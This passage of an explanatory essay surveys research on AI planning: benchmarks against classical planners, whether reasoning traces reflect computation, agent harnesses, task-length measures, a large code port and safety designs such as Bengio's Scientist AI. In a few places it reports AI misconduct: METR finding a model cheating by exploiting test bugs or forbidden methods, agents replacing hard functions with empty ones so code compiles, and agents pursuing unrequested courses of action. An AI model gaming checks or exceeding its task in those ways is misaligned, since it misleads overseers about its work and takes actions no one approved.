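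These results were the main support for the claim that language models can't plan, and they are now out of date. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compares language models with classical planners on 360 newly generated tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from a 2023 planning competition. Its results now include models from 2026. The tasks are much harder than PlanBench's. Some have hundreds of blocks and need plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each language model had one attempt per task and no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task.

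| System | Tasks solved | Solved with all names scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than the best planner, Scorpion Maidu, and came within three tasks of it when random strings replaced every meaningful name. The results differed widely between domains. Gemini solved 44 tasks to Scorpion Maidu's 23 in a domain about making sandwiches for children with allergies, but only 16 to Scorpion Maidu's 31 in one about coordinating planetary rovers.

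Corrêa and colleagues caution that the planners typically need seconds on one processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. They also note that the tasks accept any valid plan, and that classical planners are still far ahead at finding the shortest one, which is much harder.

Gemini may also have recognised some problems from its training. In its reasoning on the scrambled tasks, it regularly named four of the eight domains, including Sokoban, from their structure alone. Scrambling reduced the number of tasks it solved by a net seven in each group, from 104 in the named domains and from 141 in the others. If recognition explained its success, the loss should have been greater in the four domains it never named. But this comparison assumes that the model would have written down any domain it recognised.

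The reasoning also shows that Gemini often approached the block problems by planning to put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from scratch. This always works and needs hardly any search, though it can waste moves. Chapman's Blockhead showed in 1989 that a good routine can handle an astronomical number of arrangements. Some of the models' success may therefore come from knowing such routines and applying them accurately for hundreds of steps. Corrêa and colleagues do find that language models are especially good in domains with repetitive patterns of action. But no simple routine solves Sokoban, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban tasks, compared with Scorpion Maidu's 22.

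Results from other tests of recent models vary widely. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, found that Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% to 99% of problems in four PlanBench domains without help. GPT-5.4 solved between 7% and 49%, although OpenAI's smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77%. GPT-5.4 solved 90% to 100% when it only had to translate the problems for a classical planner and other programs corrected its translations.

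GPT-5.2 has even more inconsistent scores. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it solved 6.2% of 600 Mystery Blocksworld problems, while Claude 4.6 solved 60.5%. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), it solved all 48 block problems in a set that researchers had picked to be hard for classical planners. Fast Downward, a widely used planner, solved 13 of them within five minutes. The renaming in Mystery Blocksworld probably explains part of the difference between GPT-5.2's scores. The amount of reasoning may explain more, since developers often let users choose how long a model reasons before it answers. A low score from a model that wrote little reasoning is weak evidence about what it could do with more.

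More written reasoning doesn't help every model. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) found that prompts asking for step-by-step work raised success rates by up to 20 percentage points in three of four models and made no difference in the fourth.

### Judging a step and judging what is possible

A model can find valid plans and still be poor at some of the judgements that planning seems to require. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for separate abilities behind the scores on ACPBench-Hard, a test with eight types of question and 130 questions of each type. Some questions concern a single step or a given plan, such as which actions are possible now, what an action would change, or whether a plan works. Others concern everything that could happen later. A reachability question asks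 whether a fact could ever become true. A landmark question asks what must happen in every successful plan. In the block puzzle above, for example, A must at some point have nothing on top of it.

The researchers fitted statistical models of the kind that examiners use to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of a question. The best balance of fit and simplicity came from a model with two abilities:

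p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here p is the chance of a right answer, θ₁ and θ₂ are the abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty on each, and σ turns a difference into a probability. Because the two parts multiply, strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other. If the two parts are 95% and 20%, the chance of a right answer is 19%, and raising the 95% to 99% adds less than one percentage point.

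Huang and colleagues distinguish operational reasoning, which covers single steps, from structural enumeration, which covers what is reachable. Operational reasoning improved with model size and with written reasoning, while structural enumeration hardly improved with either. With written reasoning, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 correctly answered 93% of the questions about checking plans, but only 57% of those about reachable facts and 7% of those about reachable actions.

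To find out why, the researchers gave this model a complete, verified list of what was reachable. Its score on reachable facts rose from 57% to 70%. When it had to write a program to produce the list, the score fell to 35%, mostly because the program misdescribed the problem or listed the possibilities wrongly. The answer was right whenever the program's list was right. This suggests that the model can use a list better than it can make one. But the verified list didn't improve its answers about landmarks, and it raised the score on reachable actions to only 10%, so the lack of a list can't be the whole problem.

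The statistical evidence for two abilities is good but not overwhelming. On answers not used to fit the models, the two-ability model predicted 86.1% correctly and a one-ability model 84.7%. Huang and colleagues tested only open, fairly small language models, with at most 27 billion parameters, and accept that the leading commercial systems might behave differently.

Their findings would be compatible with those of Corrêa and colleagues even if both had used the same models. Someone can solve a block-stacking problem without considering alternatives, by moving every block onto the table and then rebuilding the stacks. Considering alternatives matters more when a wrong move can't be undone, or when no plan exists and the right answer is to stop looking for one.

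### What the text has to do with the answer

LeCun regards chain of thought as an inefficient workaround, but Kambhampati and his colleagues raise a more basic objection. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2026), they accept that the text improves answers but argue that the improvement need not depend on what the text means. Training rewards the answer, so a nonsensical trace that precedes a right answer gets the same reward as a sound one. A trace may read like human thought only because the model learned from human writing. They suggest that the text works as an addition to the prompt that brings an unfamiliar problem closer to what the model saw in training, and that it needn't make sense to a reader.

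Traces in ordinary English are hard to grade, so Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) used artificial ones in *Beyond Semantics*. They trained small networks to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a record of a standard search algorithm called A* solving it, and the resulting path. A* always explores next from the square with the lowest value of

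f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start to square n and h(n) is the distance from there to the goal, ignoring walls. Every line of the record has an exact meaning, so a program can check whether a network's own record describes a legitimate search.

The researchers then trained other networks on the same mazes but paired each maze with the search record of a different one. These networks learned to write searches unrelated to the maze they were given, yet they found a valid path in 83% of new mazes, compared with 80% for networks trained on the right records and 10% for networks trained on paths alone. On another type of maze, networks trained on mismatched records succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 56% for those trained on the right records.

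Reinforcement learning didn't restore the link between valid search records and valid paths. For networks trained on correct records of the second type of maze, it raised the share of valid paths from 56% to 89%, but the share of those paths that came with a valid search record fell from 81% to 43%. Longer traces weren't a reliable sign of harder thinking either. Trace length closely followed the maze's difficulty on mazes like those in training, but the relationship disappeared on an unfamiliar type.

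A later study by Puduppully and colleagues, which also involved Kambhampati, partly supports the opposite conclusion. They used artificial school arithmetic problems in which each quantity depends on others, so a program can check every written step. They trained small networks on problems needing up to 15 operations and tested them on harder ones.

| Text before the answer in training | Accuracy at 15 operations | Accuracy at 23 operations |
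|---|---|---|
| Valid steps | 98.8% | 58.0% |
| Valid steps, first 10% of sentences scrambled | 98.5% | 60.1% |
| Valid steps, first 30% of sentences scrambled | 74.9% | 27.8% |
| Steps from another problem | 19.9% | 17.4% |
| None | 24.7% | 17.7% |

A network that always answered zero would be right about 15% of the time, so the last two rows show almost no ability on the hardest problems. The content of the steps clearly mattered in this task. Text from another problem was no better than no text, although it had helped a great deal in the mazes.

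The structure of the problems may explain the difference. A network can follow many corridors of a maze in parallel, somewhat as the Sokoban network extends several routes at once. A long chain of arithmetic can't easily be split up this way, so the network has to write down intermediate results, as the models that Xu and colleagues tested apparently did when counting digits.

Even in the arithmetic problems, a useful trace wasn't always correct. Among right answers to the hardest problems, 31.6% followed an invalid trace, compared with only 0.5% on familiar problems with 15 operations, although the network had seen only valid traces in training. Some of the right answers that followed invalid traces were probably lucky. Nearly half of the invalid traces were malformed, but the rest looked sound and went wrong only in using a quantity that the problem didn't call for. So a reader who had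 learned to trust the traces on familiar problems would be misled more often on new ones.

Puduppully and colleagues also re-examined some evidence for planning in these networks. Earlier researchers had noticed that the networks calculate only the quantities a question needs, and took this to mean that the networks plan their solutions. But every training question asked about the last quantity in the chain, so a network could avoid unneeded quantities by always working towards the last one. Puduppully and colleagues tested this on problems with more irrelevant quantities than usual. When they changed which quantity the question asked about, the share of correct solutions with unnecessary steps rose from about 1% to nearly 10%, and most of the extra steps led towards the quantity originally asked about. This weakens the earlier interpretation, although most correct solutions still had no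 unnecessary steps.

Studies of full-sized reasoning models partly answer the objection. For *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted hints into the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen models and concluded that the reasoning influences the models' answers. *Thought Anchors* (2025) identifies individual sentences with an unusually large influence on the rest of the trace and the final answer. These findings are evidence that the text affects the answer, but they don't prove that it does so by being sound reasoning, because Kambhampati and his colleagues would also expect a change in the text to change the answer.

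People's accounts of their own thinking are often wrong too, but this does not mean that people never plan. The comparison is limited, because people usually give these accounts afterwards, while a model writes its trace before it answers. Whether or not a trace reflects planning, it can lead people to trust a model when they shouldn't. Kambhampati and his colleagues report an experiment in which people who saw a model's reasoning became more likely to accept its wrong answers.

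### When a plan counts as explicit

A written plan is explicit in that anyone can read it. If it lists definite actions, a program can check it without information about how the model found it. The dispute about traces therefore doesn't affect the scores reported by Corrêa and colleagues, which depend only on the final plans.

The text before the plan might also be the search that produced the plan. In the block puzzle, this would mean that the model chose to move C to the table because it had written that A was at the bottom of the pile. Researchers could test this by editing the text, much as Bush and colleagues edited the activations of the Sokoban network. They might change it to state that the table had no free space. If the model then looked for a plan that didn't use the table, the text would be serving as part of its world model. If the model wrote the same three moves anyway, the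 text would probably be irrelevant to the choice.

On present evidence, whether written reasoning is planning depends on the problem. When each step needs the result of the one before, text with the right content makes a large difference, and the process can reasonably be called written planning even if some lines are wrong. When a network can do the work in parallel, its text may not match what it computes. The maze networks that wrote irrelevant searches still found valid paths, so any planning they did must have been latent. Kambhampati's objection is therefore stronger against inferring a model's plans from its written reasoning than against the claim that the model plans.

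Nobody designed a planner in either case, but the models still produced valid plans hundreds of steps long. This is the best evidence so far that a machine can need planning without a designed planner. The evidence comes from problems with exact rules, and the training that made these plans possible also relied on answers that a program could check. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that developers can use a learned judge where no exact check exists, but such a judge makes mistakes, and training can reward a model for exploiting them.

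A written plan also has less control over what happens next than a designed planner's output usually does. Ordinary software carries out a route-finder's instructions exactly, but a language model has to interpret its own plan each time it acts, as a person interprets spoken directions, and may depart from the plan. Kambhampati and his colleagues make an exception for the commands that a model sends to outside tools. The receiving program must be able to interpret these commands, and they commit the model to an action it may be unable to undo, such as deleting a file.

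## Whether today's AI agents carry plans through

Nobody had to carry out the plans in Corrêa and colleagues' tests. An agent that carries out a plan also has to deal with events the plan didn't allow for, and keep track of the plan while doing so.

### A model in a loop

An agent in 2026 is usually a language model that an ordinary program, often called a harness, runs in a loop. The harness sends the model a task and a list of tools. The model writes some reasoning and then a command, such as one to open a file or run a test. The harness executes the command, adds the result to the text and runs the model again, until the model finishes or reaches a limit on time or tokens.

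The model's parameters normally stay fixed during the task, so the agent's record of its progress has to be in that text or somewhere the agent can look it up. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long task produces more than that. Some harnesses then delete the oldest messages (truncation), while others have the model replace them with a summary (compaction). A plan from the first hour survives truncation only if the agent has since repeated it or saved it elsewhere, and it survives compaction only if the summary includes it.

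Many agents therefore also keep their plans in files, as notes or a task list that they reread and tick off. An agent can also hand parts of a job to helper agents with their own context windows, which leaves room in its own window for the overall plan and the helpers' reports. Rao and Georgeff's agents also stored their intentions separately, but their program consulted that store on every cycle. A language model may fail to reread its list, or may read it and do something else.

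### Games without instructions

Results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, show that an agent's performance depends heavily on where it keeps its plan. The player sees a grid, takes turns and gets no instructions, so she has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. ARC Prize, which runs the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve all of them. Scores depend on how many actions a player needs compared with people, so a player who tries everything until something works scores poorly.

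At first, language models could hardly play the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. A later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deletion, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.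 According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard setup for every company's models to keep the comparison fair.

ARC Prize has since begun to report both kinds of result. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for the model that OpenAI released in September 2026:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
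| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between turns and compacts long conversations. The same model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, so most of the gap must come from what it could retain. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

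In the bottom row, the score rose by more than 61 points even though the model was set to do no reasoning. Preserved reasoning alone can't easily explain that gain, since the model presumably had little reasoning to preserve. Compaction, or a fuller record of earlier turns, probably accounts for much of it. ARC Prize doesn't report separate results for the two features.

ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. This is reasonable, because any agent on a long enough task will have to decide what to write down. But the human players could remember their thinking from one move earlier, so in that respect the Provider Adapter is closer to their conditions. If the commuter forgot her reasoning at every junction and had only a card of notes, she would probably drive badly, but that wouldn't prove she couldn't plan.

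Astra's notes were unusually precise. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, how they behaved and which steps of a plan remained. One note lists, in order, three changes the model had to make to two mechanisms. In a different harness, which let it run code, Astra wrote its own search algorithms and planners for each game. For one maze game, it also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened. A system without a built-in planner can therefore write one during the task, which weakens the case for building one in, at least for problems whose rules the system can work out.

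With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still doesn't claim Astra is an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that OpenAI released a successor on 17 November.

### When to stop and plan

In the ReAct method, the model reasons before every action, so it can change its plan at every step. Bratman's imaginary robot Rosie would waste a lot of time that way. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, apply a similar argument to language models. An agent should make a new plan only when

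E[V(c, p_new)] − V(c, p_old) > C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise

Here c is the agent's current information, p_old is its current plan, p_new is the new plan it would make, and V is the reward it can expect from following a plan. The drawbacks on the right are the text the agent must write, the delay, and the instability from switching plans too often.

To test this, the researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, two tasks. It played Crafter, a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, and searched a network of points it could see only in part. They told it to plan at every step, at intervals such as every second or fourth step, or never. In both tasks it did best when it planned at some steps but not all. In the network search, the agent that planned at every step backtracked the most, which suggests that it kept dropping one plan for another. Telling models to plan "only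 when necessary" didn't work well, because they often planned either every time or never.

Training worked better. Paglieri and colleagues trained a smaller Llama model on 1,024 example games, in which some moves came with written plans, and then with reinforcement learning in Crafter. It did better than a model trained on the same moves without the plans. But when they used only reinforcement learning, so that the model hadn't first learned from examples how to use plans, the version that could write plans did worse than the version that couldn't.

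The trained agent slightly outscored the 70-billion-parameter model (0.387 against 0.379) while writing 85% fewer tokens. But it completed only 20% of its plans, up from 16% before reinforcement learning, according to a language model used to evaluate its games. It never collected diamonds, the game's last achievement, when it played alone, but it did when a person wrote the plans, so it could evidently carry out better plans than it could make.

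When the researchers raised the penalty for writing plans, the agent wrote fewer of them and its scores didn't fall much. The researchers suggest that it had learned to do some of the planning internally. Many of the written plans may also never have helped.

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models on writing a whole plan in advance and on choosing the next step of a task already under way. GPT-5 got 74.5% of whole plans and 77.4% of next steps right. The older GPT-4o got 19.5% and 57.6%. The two sets of tasks were different, but the gap remained when the researchers tested both kinds of planning on the same 300 tasks. Adding irrelevant tools to the list also hurt whole plans more. GPT-5's score fell from 77.3% to 55.4% on whole plans and from 85.3% to 78.7% on next steps.

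They then had three models carry out 200 tasks in each of two simulated environments, ToolSandbox and τ²-bench. The models started immediately, wrote a plan first, or wrote a plan and revised it after criticism. The ToolSandbox score is a percentage that measures how closely the agent's actions match a reference, and the τ²-bench score is an average reward.

| Environment | Model | No plan | Plan first | Revised plan |
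|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox | GPT-4o | 76.3 | 79.2 | 83.3 |
| ToolSandbox | Qwen3-VL-235B | 80.7 | 79.1 | 84.6 |
| ToolSandbox | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.5 | 86.0 | 89.4 |
| τ²-bench | GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| τ²-bench | Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| τ²-bench | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

Planning first helped in five of the six comparisons, though often only a little. Revision helped in all six, but the criticism came from Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model, so these results don't show what the agents could have done alone. In a separate test, Qwen3-VL-235B reviewed its own whole plans with a checklist of common errors, and the share it got right rose from 29% to 58%. Reviewing its choice of next step lowered its score from 78% to 74% with the checklist and to 67% without it. Sun and colleagues think the extra reflection led it to replace good choices with worse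 ones.

Both studies suggest that deliberation helps more with the plan as a whole than with each step. Neither tested the leading models of late 2026, and developers now train models on long tasks with tools, so the best planning frequency may have changed.

### How long a task an agent can finish

The best-known measure of what agents can carry through is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

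The horizon measures difficulty, and agents usually finish such tasks much faster than people do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them separately. A typical long task is fixing a complicated system in which each repair reveals a new fault, and the next step makes sense only to someone who knows what has been tried. To succeed, an agent must keep track of its work, but it can also fail because of one step it doesn't know how to do.

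An agent with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of success across two-hour tasks as a group, but its chances can vary widely from task to task. METR tested GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

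In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbade, and that the model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

METR published its newest results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies partly on an account in The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold a year and reach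 a working year of 50 weeks in about 20 months.

METR's tasks mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can usually score the results. METR times people who are new to each task, so someone who knew the project would be faster. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when the scoring covers the overall quality of the work. Faisal reports that in the November tests, no model met the required standard on work that depends on judgement.

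### Eleven days of translating Bun

Bun runs programs written in JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler catches many memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents using a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 translated 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed about a year. He is not a neutral source, because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025. But the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found good evidence in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that it was already running on the Rust version of Bun.

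Sumner made the two main decisions himself, which were to translate everything at once and to stay close to the original. The work then went roughly as follows:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with the model how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and the model saved the results as a written guide. Agents produced a second guide about how each part of the program should manage memory.
2. Agents translated three files as a trial and then all 1,448. One agent wrote each translation, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the code but not the writer's reasoning.
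3. The compiler listed about 16,000 errors, and 64 agents divided them up and fixed them.
4. Agents worked through the failing tests. Within two days of the first run on Bun's test servers, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. Sumner accepted the new version once every test passed.

Parts of this plan were in the guides, the scripts that ran the loops, and the lists of errors and failing tests, and Sumner kept track of the rest. No single context window held all of it. Sumner spent most of the 11 days monitoring the agents and changing their instructions when something went wrong. Early on, some agents ran commands that interfered with the others' work. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, agents replaced difficult functions with empty ones.

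The post on Bun's website lists 19 known faults that the translation introduced, all since fixed. One came from a forgotten intention: an agent had set a size limit to a temporary value, with a comment that a later phase would supply the right one. The temporary value stayed in the code, all the tests passed, and some users' projects then exceeded the limit. As with Shallice and Burgess's patients, nothing in view reminded the agents to go back to it. For most of the port, an error message or a failing test reminded them what to do.

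By METR's standard, much of the port was many short tasks, since agents could translate most files separately. Some of the work, such as untangling parts that depended on one another in a circle, required a plan for the whole program. The project was also unusually easy to check, because the old program defined what the new one should do and the tests made more than a million separate checks.

### Work that is harder to check

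Agents seem to do worse on messier work than this. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of tasks agents can complete inside companies. He finds that the length of real OpenAI research tasks that agents could complete at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Five months is a short time to judge a trend, but his data come from actual work.

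In November, the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, a test of realistic tasks from 11 fields with an eight-hour limit per task. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded on only 12% of the tasks. Every model scored zero in law. In finance, where an agent may have to find what it needs among thousands of files, only one model scored above zero. SemiAnalysis says that safety filters lowered some of the scores. We also can't tell from a success rate alone whether an agent lost track of its plan or lacked the knowledge to make a good one.

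Agents in 2026 also pursued long courses of action that nobody had requested, as METR reported in August.

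## Whether an AGI could plan without pursuing plans of its own

Nobody had asked those agents to do what they did, but developers had already given them tasks, tools and freedom to act. We therefore can't tell from their behaviour whether the ability to plan is enough to make a system pursue plans. Researchers were arguing about this long before such agents existed.

### Showing the plan to a person

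In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then one of the two heads of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, for assuming that an AGI would be an agent. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his alternative, which he called tool AI. His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. The argument runs roughly like this:

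1. Choosing an action has separate steps: considering possible actions, scoring them, and carrying one out.
2. If programmers can separate these steps, they can replace the last one with a clear summary for a person to read.
3. A program that only scores actions and summarises the results has no reason to deceive anyone.
4. So an AGI could plan as a tool, and would be much safer that way.

Karnofsky was not highly confident that intelligence always divides into steps like this, but the commuter's route-finder works this way. It compares 52 minutes by ferry with 55 by the northern bridge, and she does the driving. If it needed better data about the ferry, it could display a request for her to collect it.

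Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, replied that finding good plans for hard problems already takes a powerful optimiser, because the planner has to choose well which actions to score. Researchers needed about 30 years of mathematics and programming to write a program that solves any Rubik's Cube position in at most 20 moves. A planner that beat people at such problems would have to do original research and write its own programs.

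Yudkowsky also argued that displaying the plan can itself do harm. The program has to choose among many possible explanations, so its designers must give it a rule for choosing. If the route-finder's rule is to maximise how often drivers accept its suggestion, it may display "40 minutes by ferry", which is true on only seven mornings in ten but will probably persuade more drivers than "52 minutes on average, sometimes 80". If the rule is to leave drivers with accurate beliefs, the program may favour the northern bridge only because its time is easier to predict. The commuter could discover either fault by trying both routes for a few weeks. But if a program produced a DNA sequence for a protein that would supposedly cure cancer, nobody could check the claim by reading the sequence.

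These are good reasons to distrust a tool's output, but they don't make the tool an agent. A chess program can search millions of positions to advise a player without moving a piece. Yudkowsky claimed only that building tool AI safely would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent, not that tool AI was the wrong design.

### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that general intelligence could take the form of many AI services, each with a bounded task. One service would develop new ones, so the collection could eventually cover every task without containing an agent that did them all. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* gives the example of a superhuman version of Google Translate, which would still only translate.

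Planning would be another service. Drexler answers Yudkowsky's worry about explanations by distinguishing two ways to optimise advice. An adviser could choose the message m with the highest

E[U | the client receives m]

where U measures how good the result is and E is its expected value. This rewards manipulation, because a misleading message might get a better result. Or the adviser could choose the action a with the highest

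E[U | the client does a]

Here the adviser scores the ferry by assuming the commuter takes it. Persuading her doesn't improve the score, so the adviser gains nothing by exaggerating. This removes one motive for manipulation, but somebody still has to decide how to present the result. Drexler accepts that competition may favour advisers whose messages appeal to clients for bad reasons.

Drexler also expected AGI agents to offer no compelling value beyond what services could provide. Companies have since built general-purpose agents on a large scale, so customers evidently see some value in them. Most of these agents still work on tasks that a person assigns and can stop, which makes them closer to Drexler's services than to a system with lasting goals of its own.

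### Whether coherent choices imply goals

Some people have argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will have goals because it will make coherent choices. Suppose the commuter would pay £1 to switch from the ferry to the bridge, £1 to switch from the bridge to a tunnel, and £1 to switch from the tunnel back to the ferry. After three trades she would have the ferry again and be £3 poorer. Mathematicians have proved that an agent whose choices satisfy a few consistency conditions, including one that rules out such circles, chooses as if it were maximising expected utility:

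EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over outcomes o

where P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o after action a and U(o) is a number for how much the agent values it. The argument concludes that a highly capable AI would push the world towards whatever outcomes it values most.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected in 2018 that this doesn't follow, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates his objection with a creature that only twitches on the ground. It maximises a utility function that gives 1 to the history in which it twitches exactly as it does and 0 to every other, so it counts as coherent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also states that coherence alone rules out no behaviour.

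Grace still thinks coherence pushes systems towards goals. If a system already has some preferences about outcomes but pursues them inconsistently, it can satisfy them better by becoming consistent, which makes it more goal-directed. Other critics of Shah argue that training would tend to remove a preference for something like driving in circles, because reinforcement learning scores agents on results and an agent that drove in circles would score badly.

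Both replies are plausible, but they assume that the system cares about outcomes, a premise the theorem doesn't contain. Shah has never denied that people are likely to build such systems, and he now thinks it more likely because deep reinforcement learning seems to him a more promising route to AGI than it once did. Whether an AGI would care about outcomes depends on what training produces, which can't be settled by mathematics about rational choice.

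### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, wants to build a system that predicts and explains but has no goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call it the Scientist AI. It has a world model that generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Because several theories may fit the data, the ideal answer is an average over them:

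P(y | x, D) = Σ P(y | x, T) × P(T | D), summed over theories T

where x is the question and its context, y is a possible answer, and D is the data.

One proposed use of the Scientist AI is as a guardrail that checks an agent's proposed actions. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Scientist AI predicts the consequences, and a separate program compares the predictions with preset limits before it allows the action. Suppose that under one theory, which has a probability of 90%, the patch has a 0.1% chance of causing an outage. Under another, which has a probability of 10%, the patch disables the backups and has a 20% chance of causing an outage. The average is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0209, or about 2.1%. If the limit is 1%, the guardrail blocks the patch, whereas a system that relied only on the more likely theory would allow it.

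Most of the design is meant to stop the predictor from acquiring goals during training. A system rewarded for accurate forecasts could learn to make forecasts that bring themselves about. For example, a traffic forecast could send so many drivers to one bridge that it jams as predicted. *AI Safety* describes "consequence-invariant" training, in which the effects of its predictions can't raise the predictor's training score. Bengio and colleagues would also ask the system for predictions about an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no influence. The training data distinguish what is true from what someone said, so that the system learns to explain human claims and motives without imitating them.

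Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, at Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, distinguish three components of agency: the actions available to a system, how far it is directed at goals, and its intelligence. They aim to limit the first two while increasing the third.

In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* announced a mathematical argument that an AI can make predictions without pursuing plans of its own. The proof, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, concerns a predictor that people use with a guardrail. To be dangerous, the predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The proof assumes that few of the possible starting networks contain this pattern and that training does not directly reward it. Under these assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

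As a rough illustration, if a harmful scheme had to get past 20 questions and the predictor independently underestimated the harm on one question in ten, the scheme's probability of success would be 10⁻²⁰. But errors often have a common cause. If one false belief about computer security affected all 20 answers, the probability could be close to one in ten. The proof therefore depends heavily on its assumptions about training, which researchers would have to test on real systems.

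Even if the predictor works as intended, it doesn't plan by itself, because it doesn't choose actions. In the bridge example, someone would have to ask how long each route would take and then compare the answers. A very short program could do that and pass the best route to a self-driving car. The combination would be an agent, which the proof doesn't rule out. Bengio's design gives good reason to think that knowledge about the future can exist without goals, but it leaves people to decide whether to add them.

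### Long tasks and competition

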